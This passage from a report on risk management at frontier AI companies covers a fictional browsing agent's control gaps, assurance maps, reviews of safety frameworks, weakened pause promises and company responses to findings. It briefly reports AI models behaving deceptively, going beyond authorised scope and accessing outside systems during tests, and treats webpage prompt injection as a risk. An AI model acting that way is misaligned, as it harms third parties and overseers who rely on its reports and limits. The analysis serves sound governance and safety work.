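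Sometimes the analyst can't examine the evidence directly. Auditing standards allow for this by distinguishing "reasonable assurance", which requires sufficient and appropriate evidence, from "limited assurance", which requires less. According to Gomez and colleagues, when METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions rather than inspecting the sensitive evidence directly. An analyst who has to work this way should record in the table that a control was described to them but that they didn't see it working.

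### How a missing owner comes to light

The fictional company's registers list an owner for 27 of the 32 cells. The analyst asks everyone named whether they accept the job, and confirms an owner for only 20 cells. Of the other seven entries, three name only a team, two name two people, one names somebody who has left, and one names somebody who thinks the job belongs to another team. The table shows four of these seven entries and one of the five blank cells.

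| Risk and stage | Owner in the register | What the analyst learns |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions, testing | "Testing team" | No member of the team has taken the job |
| Hidden instructions, public use | Training lead and product lead | Each expects the other to decide whether to suspend the agent |
| Theft of the model, testing | A security engineer | The engineer left in August, and nobody took over |
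| False information sent to a website, testing | Testing lead | The testing lead thinks security checks what the agent sends, but security checks only what it receives |
| Hidden instructions, internal use | Blank | All five leads thought of employees as testers, so none of them had considered this stage |

The testing lead's entry looked complete, and only a conversation with both leads revealed the problem. The blank entry appeared even though none of the five teams had made a mistake within its own area, because those areas together did not cover the agent's whole life. A list of risks without stages could have hidden this gap, since hidden instructions do have an owner during training.

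### Classifying and ranking the gaps

After the interviews and tests, the analyst fills in the whole table. "C" means a control exists on paper, "O" means it has a single named owner, and "T" means someone has tested it in the past six months.

| Risk | Severity | Training | Testing | Internal use | Public use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions on a webpage take over the agent | Severe | C O T | C | None | C |
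| A user directs the agent to attack computers | Severe | C O | C O | None | C O T |
| Someone steals the model | Severe | C O | C | C | C O |
| The agent leaks private data | Moderate | None | C O T | C O | C T |
| The agent sends false information to a website | Moderate | None | C | None | C O |
| The agent buys something without permission | Moderate | O | C O T | C | C O T |
| The agent overloads a website with requests | Minor | C O T | C O T | C O T | C O T |
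| The agent misreports what a page contains | Minor | C O T | C O T | C O T | C O T |

Twenty-six cells (81%) have a control on paper, 20 (63%) have a single named owner and 14 (44%) have a recent test. Only 13 (41%) have all three, because the control against data leaks in public use has been tested but has no owner. That number can't be worked out from the three percentages alone, since with the same totals, anywhere from 2 to 14 cells could have both an owner and a recent test.

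Each incomplete cell needs a category because the remedies differ. Five cells have nothing. Six have only a control on paper, and another six have a control and an owner but no recent test. The remaining two are the cell for data leaks, whose control has no owner, and the cell for unwanted purchases during training, which has an owner but no control. The product lead explains that the agent cannot pay for anything at that stage. This may be a good reason to have no control, but the analyst should write it down because it will stop being true if somebody gives the agent a payment card.

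In the percentages, a stolen model also counts the same as an overloaded website. Suppose the company corrects for this by giving each cell a weight of 10 for a severe risk, 3 for a moderate one and 1 for a minor one. The 12 severe cells are then worth 120 points, the 12 moderate cells 36 and the 8 minor cells 8, for a total of 164.

| Measure | Share of cells | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Control on paper | 26 of 32 (81%) | 132 of 164 (80%) |
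| Single named owner | 20 of 32 (63%) | 86 of 164 (52%) |
| Test in the past six months | 14 of 32 (44%) | 40 of 164 (24%) |

Weighting hardly changes the figure for controls on paper but almost halves the figure for tests. The teams have tested all 8 minor cells but only 2 of the 12 severe ones, perhaps because it is much easier to check whether an agent has misread a page than whether a spy could steal the model. If the company had instead tested all the severe cells and two moderate ones, it would still have tested 44% of the cells, but the weighted figure would be 77%.

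The analyst needs to consider both severity and exposure when deciding which gap to close first. Exposure means how often the hazard could arise and how many people it could affect. Hidden instructions are a severe risk in both public and internal use. The agent might visit millions of pages a day for customers and only a few thousand for employees, which is a reason to start with public use. But the employees' agent may be able to read the company's code, and it has no control against hidden instructions. The company could reasonably put either gap first, but it should record why.

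The last step is to turn each gap into an entry that someone can act on. Gomez and colleagues give an example in which a company deletes its logs on the usual schedule, before anyone can use them to investigate an incident. The entry rates the risk as medium, explains that the missing data makes it harder to find causes and prevent a repeat, and recommends keeping flagged sessions longer, for example for 90 days. It also includes management's response, an owner and a due date, without which it would only describe the problem.

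### Assurance maps and combined assurance

The table of cells shows whether someone has tested a control, but not who. For hidden instructions during training, the only test was by the team that trained the model, so it does not count as assurance. An assurance map shows who did the testing. The IIA's *Coordination and Reliance* defines it as a matrix of an organisation's risks and all the internal and external parties that provide assurance on them.

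Part of the fictional company's map, which the analyst draws up in December, might look like this:

| Risk | Team that runs the control | Risk staff | Internal audit | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions take over the agent | October | Never | Never | Never |
| A user directs the agent to attack computers | April | Never | Never | October |
| Someone steals the model | April | Never | Never | March |
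| The agent misreports what a page contains | November | November | September | October |

Four groups have recently checked a minor risk, but nobody independent has ever checked the company's defences against hidden instructions. Each group's plan may have been sensible on its own. The Chartered IIA, the British professional body for internal auditors, suggests that even someone who knows nothing about the organisation can use such a map to ask whether one risk gets too little assurance and another too much.

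HM Treasury recommends building the map in two steps. The first is to list who provides assurance on each risk or process. The second is to add the controls, rate how well they work, and judge separately whether the assurance is sufficient. The controls are rated red, amber or green, with a fourth rating for when there is too little information to tell. The judgement on assurance is a yes or no. In the guide's example, project delivery gets amber and yes, while information security gets amber and no. Both sets of controls cause some concern, but the department has good evidence about its projects and needs more about its security, a difference that a single colour would hide. The fourth rating is particularly useful for AI developers, who may otherwise rate an untested control amber as a compromise.

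Professionals disagree about who should keep the map up to date. Wolters Kluwer's *Bridging the Lines* (2025), from a company that sells audit software, describes two views. Some would give the map to the risk management staff, who are closer to daily work, and so protect the auditors' independence. Others would have internal audit create it and then hand it over to the head of risk or another senior director. Under both arrangements, the auditors do not own a document they may later have to audit.

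Companies can use the map to coordinate the people who check controls, a practice called combined assurance. Schuett explains that a board that receives reports from many separate checkers can suffer from "assurance fatigue" and still have gaps. The IIA's standards therefore require the head of internal audit to coordinate with other assurance providers and consider relying on their work. In the example, internal audit could stop checking whether the agent misreports pages, since three other groups already do, and spend the time on model theft. Under HM Treasury's *Audit and Risk Assurance Committee Handbook* (2025), a committee should likewise check that the organisation directs its limited assurance resources at the greatest risks.

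Auditors can save time by relying on another group's work, but only if that work is good. Wolters Kluwer suggests that auditors check the group's conflicts of interest, reporting lines, qualifications, methods and evidence. If the reviewers report to the manager who runs the process, auditors should not fully rely on their work without some independent validation. The head of audit remains responsible for any conclusion based on someone else's checks.

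According to Schuett, many companies find combined assurance difficult, often because they have implemented the three lines model poorly. For example, if it is unclear whether the misuse team manages a risk or monitors the people who manage it, the analyst won't know which column of the map the team's tests belong in.

### How the analysis itself can fail

The table cannot show a risk that is missing from the yardstick. Schuett expects any list of frontier AI risks to leave some out, because many have no precedent. A stage can also be missing, such as the contractors' platforms that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report left out. In the fictional example, adding a fifth column for such platforms, with eight empty cells, would reduce the share with a control on paper from 81% to 65% and the share with a recent test from 44% to 35%. The table would be more accurate, and the company would be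 no less safe.

Teams that assess their own risk coverage tend to overstate it. If the fictional analyst had accepted the registers without interviewing anyone, the analyst would have recorded an owner for 84% of the cells instead of 63%. Schuett notes that the people who evaluate a model during training are often its developers, who may play down worrying results, consciously or not, because they want to release it quickly. Similarly, if a safety framework would force a company to pause development when its safeguards are weak, staff have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Schuett suggests that internal auditors sit in on discussions of test results and challenge biased interpretations. But HM Treasury also values teams' reports about themselves, since the teams know the work and its daily problems.

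The scores are also subjective, because nobody can prove which weights are right. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 instead of 10, 3 and 1, the weighted share of recent tests in the example would be 32% instead of 24%. The percentages also depend on how a team divides up risks. If it split "misreports what a page contains" into separate rows for prices, dates and names, all of them fully tested, the unweighted share of tests would rise from 44% to 55% without any new tests. Companies should be careful about using the percentages as targets, and a board should ask to see the severe rows themselves.

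Finally, the table goes out of date. Gomez and colleagues describe how Anthropic reported in August 2025 that people were closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model, and by November had disclosed a campaign in which AI did most of the work. A severity rating from that summer would have been too low by winter. Owners also change, especially at a fast-growing company like Anthropic, which doubled its workforce to 1,300 in 2025. The IIA requires auditors to reassess risks at least once a year and recommends reviewing the assessment every quarter in fast-changing environments. Even a quarterly review may be too slow for tests of the model, since a five-month-old test probably covers a model the company has already replaced. The analyst should remove the "T" from those cells when a new model comes out, however recent the test.

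## What gaps have reviews of frontier AI companies found?

Outsiders can't interview a company's risk owners or test its controls, so their reviews mostly start from what the company publishes. The most detailed comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Its *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of 12 companies with a list of 65 criteria. SaferAI first posted the study in December 2025 and later revised some of the scores.

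### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The criteria adapt practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area. The researchers gave each company 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A company gets 0% if it never mentions a practice, and it scores higher for writing "we will" than "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked that it was consistent across companies. The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can see why it lost points.

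Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The overall score gives equal weight to four parts:

| Part of the framework | Median | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
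| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Mitigating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column uses the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 90% and 10% on two equally important criteria, and another scores 10% and 50%. They average 50% and 30%, but a company that copied the better practice on each criterion would score 70%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion in the review would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could promise much more without inventing new practices.

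However, some of those promises may be easier to make than to keep. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that the researchers considered the leading developers, and a company with less capable models may never have to act on an ambitious promise. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which scored highest for its risk committee and for external audits.

The study excluded six companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework but had not done so. Counting each of them as 0% would reduce the median from 18% to 13.5%.

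### Gaps that most companies share

Almost no company commits to looking for kinds of risk it has not yet identified. Nine of the 12 companies scored 0% on this, and the other three scored at most 10%. Most frameworks cover two to four areas, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI systems, and few companies explain why they left others out. In its first framework, OpenAI described a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete, but Stelling and colleagues did not find this commitment in the version they scored. Meta does more than most, with periodic workshops that could add new areas. But it updates its risk models only when an AI model could carry out a harmful scenario from start to finish, so it may miss dangers that appear earlier.

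Companies are also vague about how much risk they consider acceptable. A full answer would include both severity and probability, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. No company specifies both. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

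Without a limit on acceptable risk, it is hard to tell whether a safeguard is good enough. Suppose people make 200 serious attempts a year to get help with a weapon, a filter lets 1% of them through, and each success has a 1% chance of leading to a disaster. The chance of a disaster is then about 2% a year. A company that accepts a 5% annual risk could release the model, while one that accepts 1% would need a filter that lets through half as many attempts. None of the 12 companies sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse either.

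The median score for mitigating loss of control was 6%. Companies mostly describe research they are doing or intend to do. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches", and Anthropic promised to develop an "affirmative case" that a model was safe, but did not explain how. OpenAI lists several conditions that could make a misaligned model acceptable, such as being unable to carry out tasks autonomously. OpenAI would have trouble meeting that condition for a model it sells as an agent. Researchers have not solved the problem of loss of control, so vague plans may be honest, but outsiders cannot use them to judge whether a company is prepared.

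Most companies do not mention a senior executive dedicated to risk. Eight scored 0% on this measure, and only Anthropic scored above 25%. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about training and releasing models, and oversees how the company carries out its policy. The researchers could not tell whether this officer belongs to the first line, which makes decisions, or the second, which challenges them. The distinction matters because an officer who approves a launch is not well placed to challenge it independently.

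A company can also have people challenge its decisions without appointing a risk officer. OpenAI scored 0% for a risk officer but 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence on a model and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without the group, although the board can reverse them.

Seven of the 12 companies scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, with 50%, because it states that its framework is subject to independent internal audit. It is unclear whether those auditors would examine the risks and controls themselves or only check that staff had followed procedures. None of the 12 companies promises to let outside reviewers report their findings without interference.

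### Documents and practice

The most important limitation of SaferAI's study is that it scores written frameworks, and a company may do much more than its framework promises. For example, Amazon and Meta both scored 0% on internal audit, but Schuett found in 2023 that the big technology companies all seemed to have internal auditors. The zeros mean only that the two frameworks give those auditors no role.

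A company may also do less than it promises. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed to sharing test results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. Stelling and colleagues accept that their method can underrate a company that keeps good practices private and overrate one that breaks its promises. They still scored only frameworks, because a framework is a lasting commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something a company did once. Companies also publish very different amounts of other material, so including it would have made comparisons less fair.

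The scores don't measure quality either. A company could score well by defining its capability thresholds clearly, even if they were too high to catch a dangerous model. The researchers also had to make many judgements, such as whether a company had "partially" or "moderately" addressed a criterion. Three of the researchers had helped write the earlier proposal that the criteria come from, so they were partly measuring how closely companies follow recommendations they had made themselves. Nobody has shown that a company with a score of 54% causes less harm than one with 18%.

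The individual scores are therefore more useful than a total such as 18%. A board member or regulator who sees a zero for internal audit, for example, has a specific question to ask.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than risk-management frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected documents, test results and news reports up to June 3, 2026. It also surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in up to six areas each. No company got higher than a C+ overall.

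| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which are Chinese, and Mistral, which is French, had not published a framework at all.

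The governance grade covers a company's legal structure and how it treats whistleblowers, while risk officers and audits count towards the safety-framework grade. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and even the best policies scored close to zero on standards for investigating a report. Meta's written policy was reasonable, but the experts marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a person may say about the company.

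The experts' complaints about safety frameworks were similar to SaferAI's. Thresholds were rarely quantitative, and it was often unclear who could stop a release. The Future of Life Institute could not identify any internal body at Google DeepMind that could halt a release independently of the executives. xAI had no defined decision-maker, so the experts considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

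The index also found gaps in testing. None of the companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. In such a trial, researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its internal use. It disclosed that outside testers had finished only after employees had already used the model broadly for a period, so those tests offered no protection during that time.

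The two reviews agree on a lot, but they are not independent. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, although its own experts gave the grades. Both reviews could therefore miss the same things.

The reviews also disagree about some companies. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the index put Google DeepMind well ahead overall. Stelling and colleagues explain that they reward explicit commitments, and Google DeepMind often uses phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other reviews also give credit for safety research and detailed reports on models. Readers can therefore use SaferAI's ranking to see what a company must do and the index to see what it has done. But the index still depends on companies reporting truthfully, and each of its experts decides how much weight to give each indicator.

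### Weaker promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if a model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready. Pausing, which means stopping the model's training or not releasing it, is a control of last resort.

Anthropic made the clearest change in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. According to the index, Anthropic now only considers a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, although the version that SaferAI scored still committed OpenAI to halting development at its highest threshold. Google DeepMind dropped the pause commitments that earlier versions of its framework contained. Version 3.0 lets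 it justify a release by arguing that the model adds little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose. Meta's commitment to stop, as SaferAI described it, applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a harmful scenario, so Meta would not have to stop if a competitor's model could already do the same.

The companies' main reason is competition. Even before version 3, Anthropic argued in its policy that its model would add little risk if another developer had an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic might lower its requirements, but it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has similarly argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

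Another argument is that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. Stelling and colleagues cite it in connection with Anthropic's change, and it is plausible because staff who want to avoid a pause may overrate their safeguards.

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support. However, they would slow or pause only if other well-funded developers, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute points out that the proposals don't define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

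The argument from competition is strongest for misuse, because withholding a model may achieve little if criminals can already get the same help from another company's model. The argument is much weaker for accidents inside a company. A competitor's poor safeguards don't make Anthropic's own agents less likely to break into somebody's network during a test.

When companies judge their risks against their competitors', overall risk can also rise unnoticed. Suppose companies take turns releasing models, and each accepts up to 10% more risk than the riskiest model already available poses. After eight releases, the accepted risk could more than double (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), although no single release raised it by more than 10%. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar worry as a "boiling frog" dynamic. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, said in a statement published by the Future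 of Life Institute that companies were now planning to release new systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

Anthropic did at least publish a long explanation of its change, which lets outsiders dispute the reasoning. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for several other changes:

- Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in several places.
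- Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that oversaw its framework, but now refers only to an "appropriate governance function".
- Google DeepMind also removed a measurable example from one of its thresholds. The old version mentioned AI doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024, while the new one mentions only a substantial acceleration from "historical rates".

Any of these changes could reflect something the company had learned, and its internal practice may not have changed. But without an explanation, outsiders can't tell a sensible correction from a weaker standard.

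### What has changed since the reviews?

SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, so its score of 34% does not apply to version 3. Under version 2.2, outside reviewers would check only whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". In a later index, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with external reviews of its risk reports. These reviews could close part of the audit gap, because a risk report contains the company's reasoning about its models. But one of the index's experts noted that Anthropic had "no independent audit". The weaker promise to pause also opened a new gap.

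The index also credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models. SaferAI's study had already counted manipulation and some misalignment risks as covered, so internal use is the clearest improvement. The index recommends that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and get an independent audit.

Meta has added provisions on loss of control to its framework, and more detail on how harm could occur. However, the index's experts criticised Meta for narrowing the range of risks the framework covers and for not disclosing its thresholds. The lack of disclosure seems to be a step backwards, because SaferAI had given Meta a joint top score for its descriptions of thresholds. In June 2026, OpenAI's leaders could still override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and the index recommended removing that power.

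This kind of review cannot find some gaps. When SaferAI posted its study, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons work had been off for months on its contractors' platforms. Anthropic still had the highest score for mitigation, because nothing in its framework could have revealed the problem. The company disclosed the problem in its August 2026 risk report, after the index had stopped collecting evidence. In that report, Anthropic also added the platforms to the risks it considers, closing a gap that neither review had found.

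### Which gaps need new science?

Ziosi and colleagues list 39 open problems in managing the risks of frontier AI and group them by the obstacle to solving them. Eight lack a scientific or technical consensus. In 19, either frontier AI practice departs from established risk management or established methods don't fit the technology well. In the other 12, people broadly know what to do but don't do it. The list is illustrative, so these numbers don't show how serious each type is.

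The list leaves out governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt governance practices that already exist elsewhere, such as risk officers and internal audit. The table combines the two accounts.

| Gap | What stands in the way | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing loss of control | Missing science | Methods for steering a model's behaviour are unreliable |
| Removing dangerous abilities permanently | Missing science | Attackers can often restore what a developer has removed |
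| Finding unknown risks | Poor fit with established methods | Past incidents and standard techniques don't capture new or complex events well |
| Stating how much risk is acceptable | Departure from established practice | Companies set limits on a model's abilities instead of on harm |
| Judging the total risk | Departure from established practice | Companies usually accept or reject each risk separately |
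| Controlling internal use | Known practice not applied | Companies disclose little about who approves it and how |
| Making outside evaluators independent | Known practice not applied | The company often chooses and pays the evaluator |
| Appointing risk officers and using internal audit | Known practice not applied | Banks and other industries have done this for a long time |

The boundaries in the table are approximate. Better methods would help companies find unknown risks, but a company can already schedule open-ended red teaming and assign someone to add the results to its risk register. OpenAI's original framework included something similar. Measuring the probability of a catastrophe may require new science, but a company can decide what probability would be too high without it. It could publish that limit now and admit that its estimates are uncertain.

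SaferAI's scores also suggest that governance is the easiest area to improve. Combining the best existing practices would give a company 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risks. If a company with the median score in every area adopted the best governance practices and changed nothing else, its overall score would rise about 14 points to 32%, close to OpenAI's. This would not make its models safe, but more people would have the authority and information to notice unsafe ones.

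Loss of control is harder because no company has a solution that others could copy. Established risk management still requires a company to keep reducing an unacceptable risk and to hold back the product until the risk is acceptable. Pausing is one of the few controls against loss of control that doesn't require a scientific breakthrough, so the weaker promises to pause matter most for this risk, which companies are least prepared to manage.

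## What gets a gap closed once it has been found?

Credit Suisse's risk staff could see that Archegos was exceeding its limits, and OpenAI's researchers were discussing sycophancy before the company released its over-agreeable version of GPT-4o. Neither company fixed the problem in time. Closing a known gap takes several steps, and most of them are easy to put off.

### What closing a gap involves

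At the fictional company whose agent browses the web, the employees' version of the agent may be able to read the company's code, and it has no control against hidden instructions on webpages. A malicious page could therefore cause the agent to send the code to a stranger.

The company first needs to give this risk an owner, such as the security lead. The security lead needs the authority to suspend the agent's access to the code without the product lead's permission, so that the agent doesn't have to be left running while a fix is built. The security lead also needs engineers and computing time to build that fix, because switching the agent off doesn't repair it.

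The owner then has to choose a remedy.

| Remedy | What the company does | What risk remains | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Runs the browsing agent on machines that cannot reach the code | Very little, if the separation holds | Try to reach the code from those machines |
| Reduce the risk | Screens webpages and requires approval before the agent sends anything out | Attacks that get past both controls | Stage new attacks |
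| Accept the risk openly | Has an executive sign a record with a reason and an expiry date | All of it | Compare the estimate with the company's limit |

Removing the hazard is usually the most reliable remedy, because it doesn't depend on a filter recognising an attack. But employees may want the agent precisely because it can read both the code and the web. If an executive accepts the risk instead, somebody has to reconsider the decision when the acceptance expires.

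The deadline for a fix affects how much risk the company runs in the meantime. If attackers would succeed about once every two years, a fix that takes three months leaves a roughly 12% chance that someone steals the code first. The owner can avoid most of that risk by suspending the agent's access until the fix is ready. The company should also decide in advance what happens if the owner misses the deadline. For example, access could end automatically unless an executive signs an extension. Credit Suisse's committee had no such rule when it agreed to change Archegos's deposits.

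Someone other than the owner should decide whether the fix works. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a company document what it did and why, and that an outside verifier then retest the system in the settings where people use it. The verifier would also check for regressions, which are faults that the fix introduces. For example, a strict filter at the fictional company might block so many useful pages that employees paste the text into the agent by hand, which bypasses the filter.

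The retest needs attacks that the engineers haven't seen. If they built the filter using 50 attacks from a red team, it will probably stop those 50 but may not stop others. Even if it also stops 50 new attacks, the true success rate of similar attacks could still be almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

Some decisions have to go above the owner, for example when a fix would delay a launch or the tester doesn't think the fix works. Both the owner and the tester should be able to take such a dispute to the board. For routine reporting, directors probably need only a short list of severe gaps past their deadlines, with the name of the person responsible for each.

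Finally, a closed gap can reopen, so the company should record which events require another review, such as a new model, new agent permissions, a new group of users, an incident or a near miss. It should also check that each new control covers every platform, which Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not.

### Do AI companies act on outside findings?

Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to measure this in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026). They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published on frontier models between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 distinct findings in these reports, the researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a safety hazard, judging by the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these 211, 179 met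 their criteria for significant risk.

They then looked for each company's public response. A response counted only if the company documented a specific and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Companies gave no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). The researchers also documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

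However, companies may have quietly fixed some of the other 154 problems (86%), or announced a safeguard without crediting the outsiders who prompted it. They may also have had good reasons to think a finding was wrong. The study cannot distinguish between these possibilities. If companies quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%, instead of 14%. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes public reporting of outside audits as inconsistent within and across developers, which is another reason not to treat silence as inaction. But silence is still a problem, because nobody outside the company can retest a fix that it has never described.

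Companies could easily provide more information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses evaluators who work inside a developer, as METR has done in pilot projects. When these evaluators publish their findings, the developer could publish a response stating which recommendations it will adopt, who is responsible and when they will finish. Readers could then see which recommendations the company had rejected and check on the due date whether it had carried out the rest. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude that AI companies could respond more consistently if they had formal procedures for response, remediation and follow-up, modelled on those in the food, drug, energy, transport and finance industries.

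### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies also find problems themselves. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and the other on reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

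OpenAI launched GPT-4o despite its testers' vague doubts, whereas the doubts about Astra came from tests that allowed a direct comparison with an earlier model. The decision on Astra also fit OpenAI's promise, made after the sycophancy episode, that deception could block a launch. It was probably expensive, because OpenAI had described Astra as state of the art in areas including software engineering and science.

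In August, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI tightened its controls on network access and permissions. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the pause was to give the company time to strengthen its safeguards.

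Shelving a model protects customers from it but does not fix whatever made it deceptive. Employees may also keep using a model that the public never receives. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as after release. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). The best evidence that OpenAI had closed the gap would be better scores for this model on the same two evaluations, preferably run by someone outside OpenAI.

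Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. A company with sole control over its releases can approve one as well as block it, and it may be more tempted to approve one when a competitor has just launched a better model.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

A company's staff often notice a gap first, but managers may not act on their warnings. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before its agents hacked Hugging Face. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster testing, which went ahead without appropriate security checks.

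On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

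The researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public statements do not establish who is right. The two sides may partly be describing the same conduct, since a conversation with an evaluator can involve sensitive information. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to restrict such information, because a leak could help someone steal a model or get around its safeguards. But an evaluator who hears only from authorised spokespeople may never learn where the weak points are. A written agreement on what staff may tell the evaluator, and how, would make it easier to tell a security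 breach from a disclosure the company merely dislikes.

Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make OpenAI slower to find its next gap, because employees who aren't sure which conversations are safe may have fewer of them. Nobody has published data on whether this has happened.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 protects some of these conversations by forbidding frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. Those recipients do not include outside evaluators such as METR.

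Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. Anyone who does so receives monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors normally see the reports and responses at least once a quarter. Employees can therefore reach the board without going through the person responsible for the risk.

California's SB 53 mostly requires large developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves. Each developer must publish its framework and describe in it how the company reduces catastrophic risks, how it uses outsiders to assess those measures, and what would lead it to update the framework. Singer and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify", because companies design their own practices and disclose evidence about them, while government bodies can check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar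 laws. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU's Code.

The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer does not publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its catastrophic risks, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. The law defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A fine of that size is unlikely to outweigh the profit from launching an important model a month earlier. But several violations would cost more, and damage to the company's reputation might matter more than the fine.

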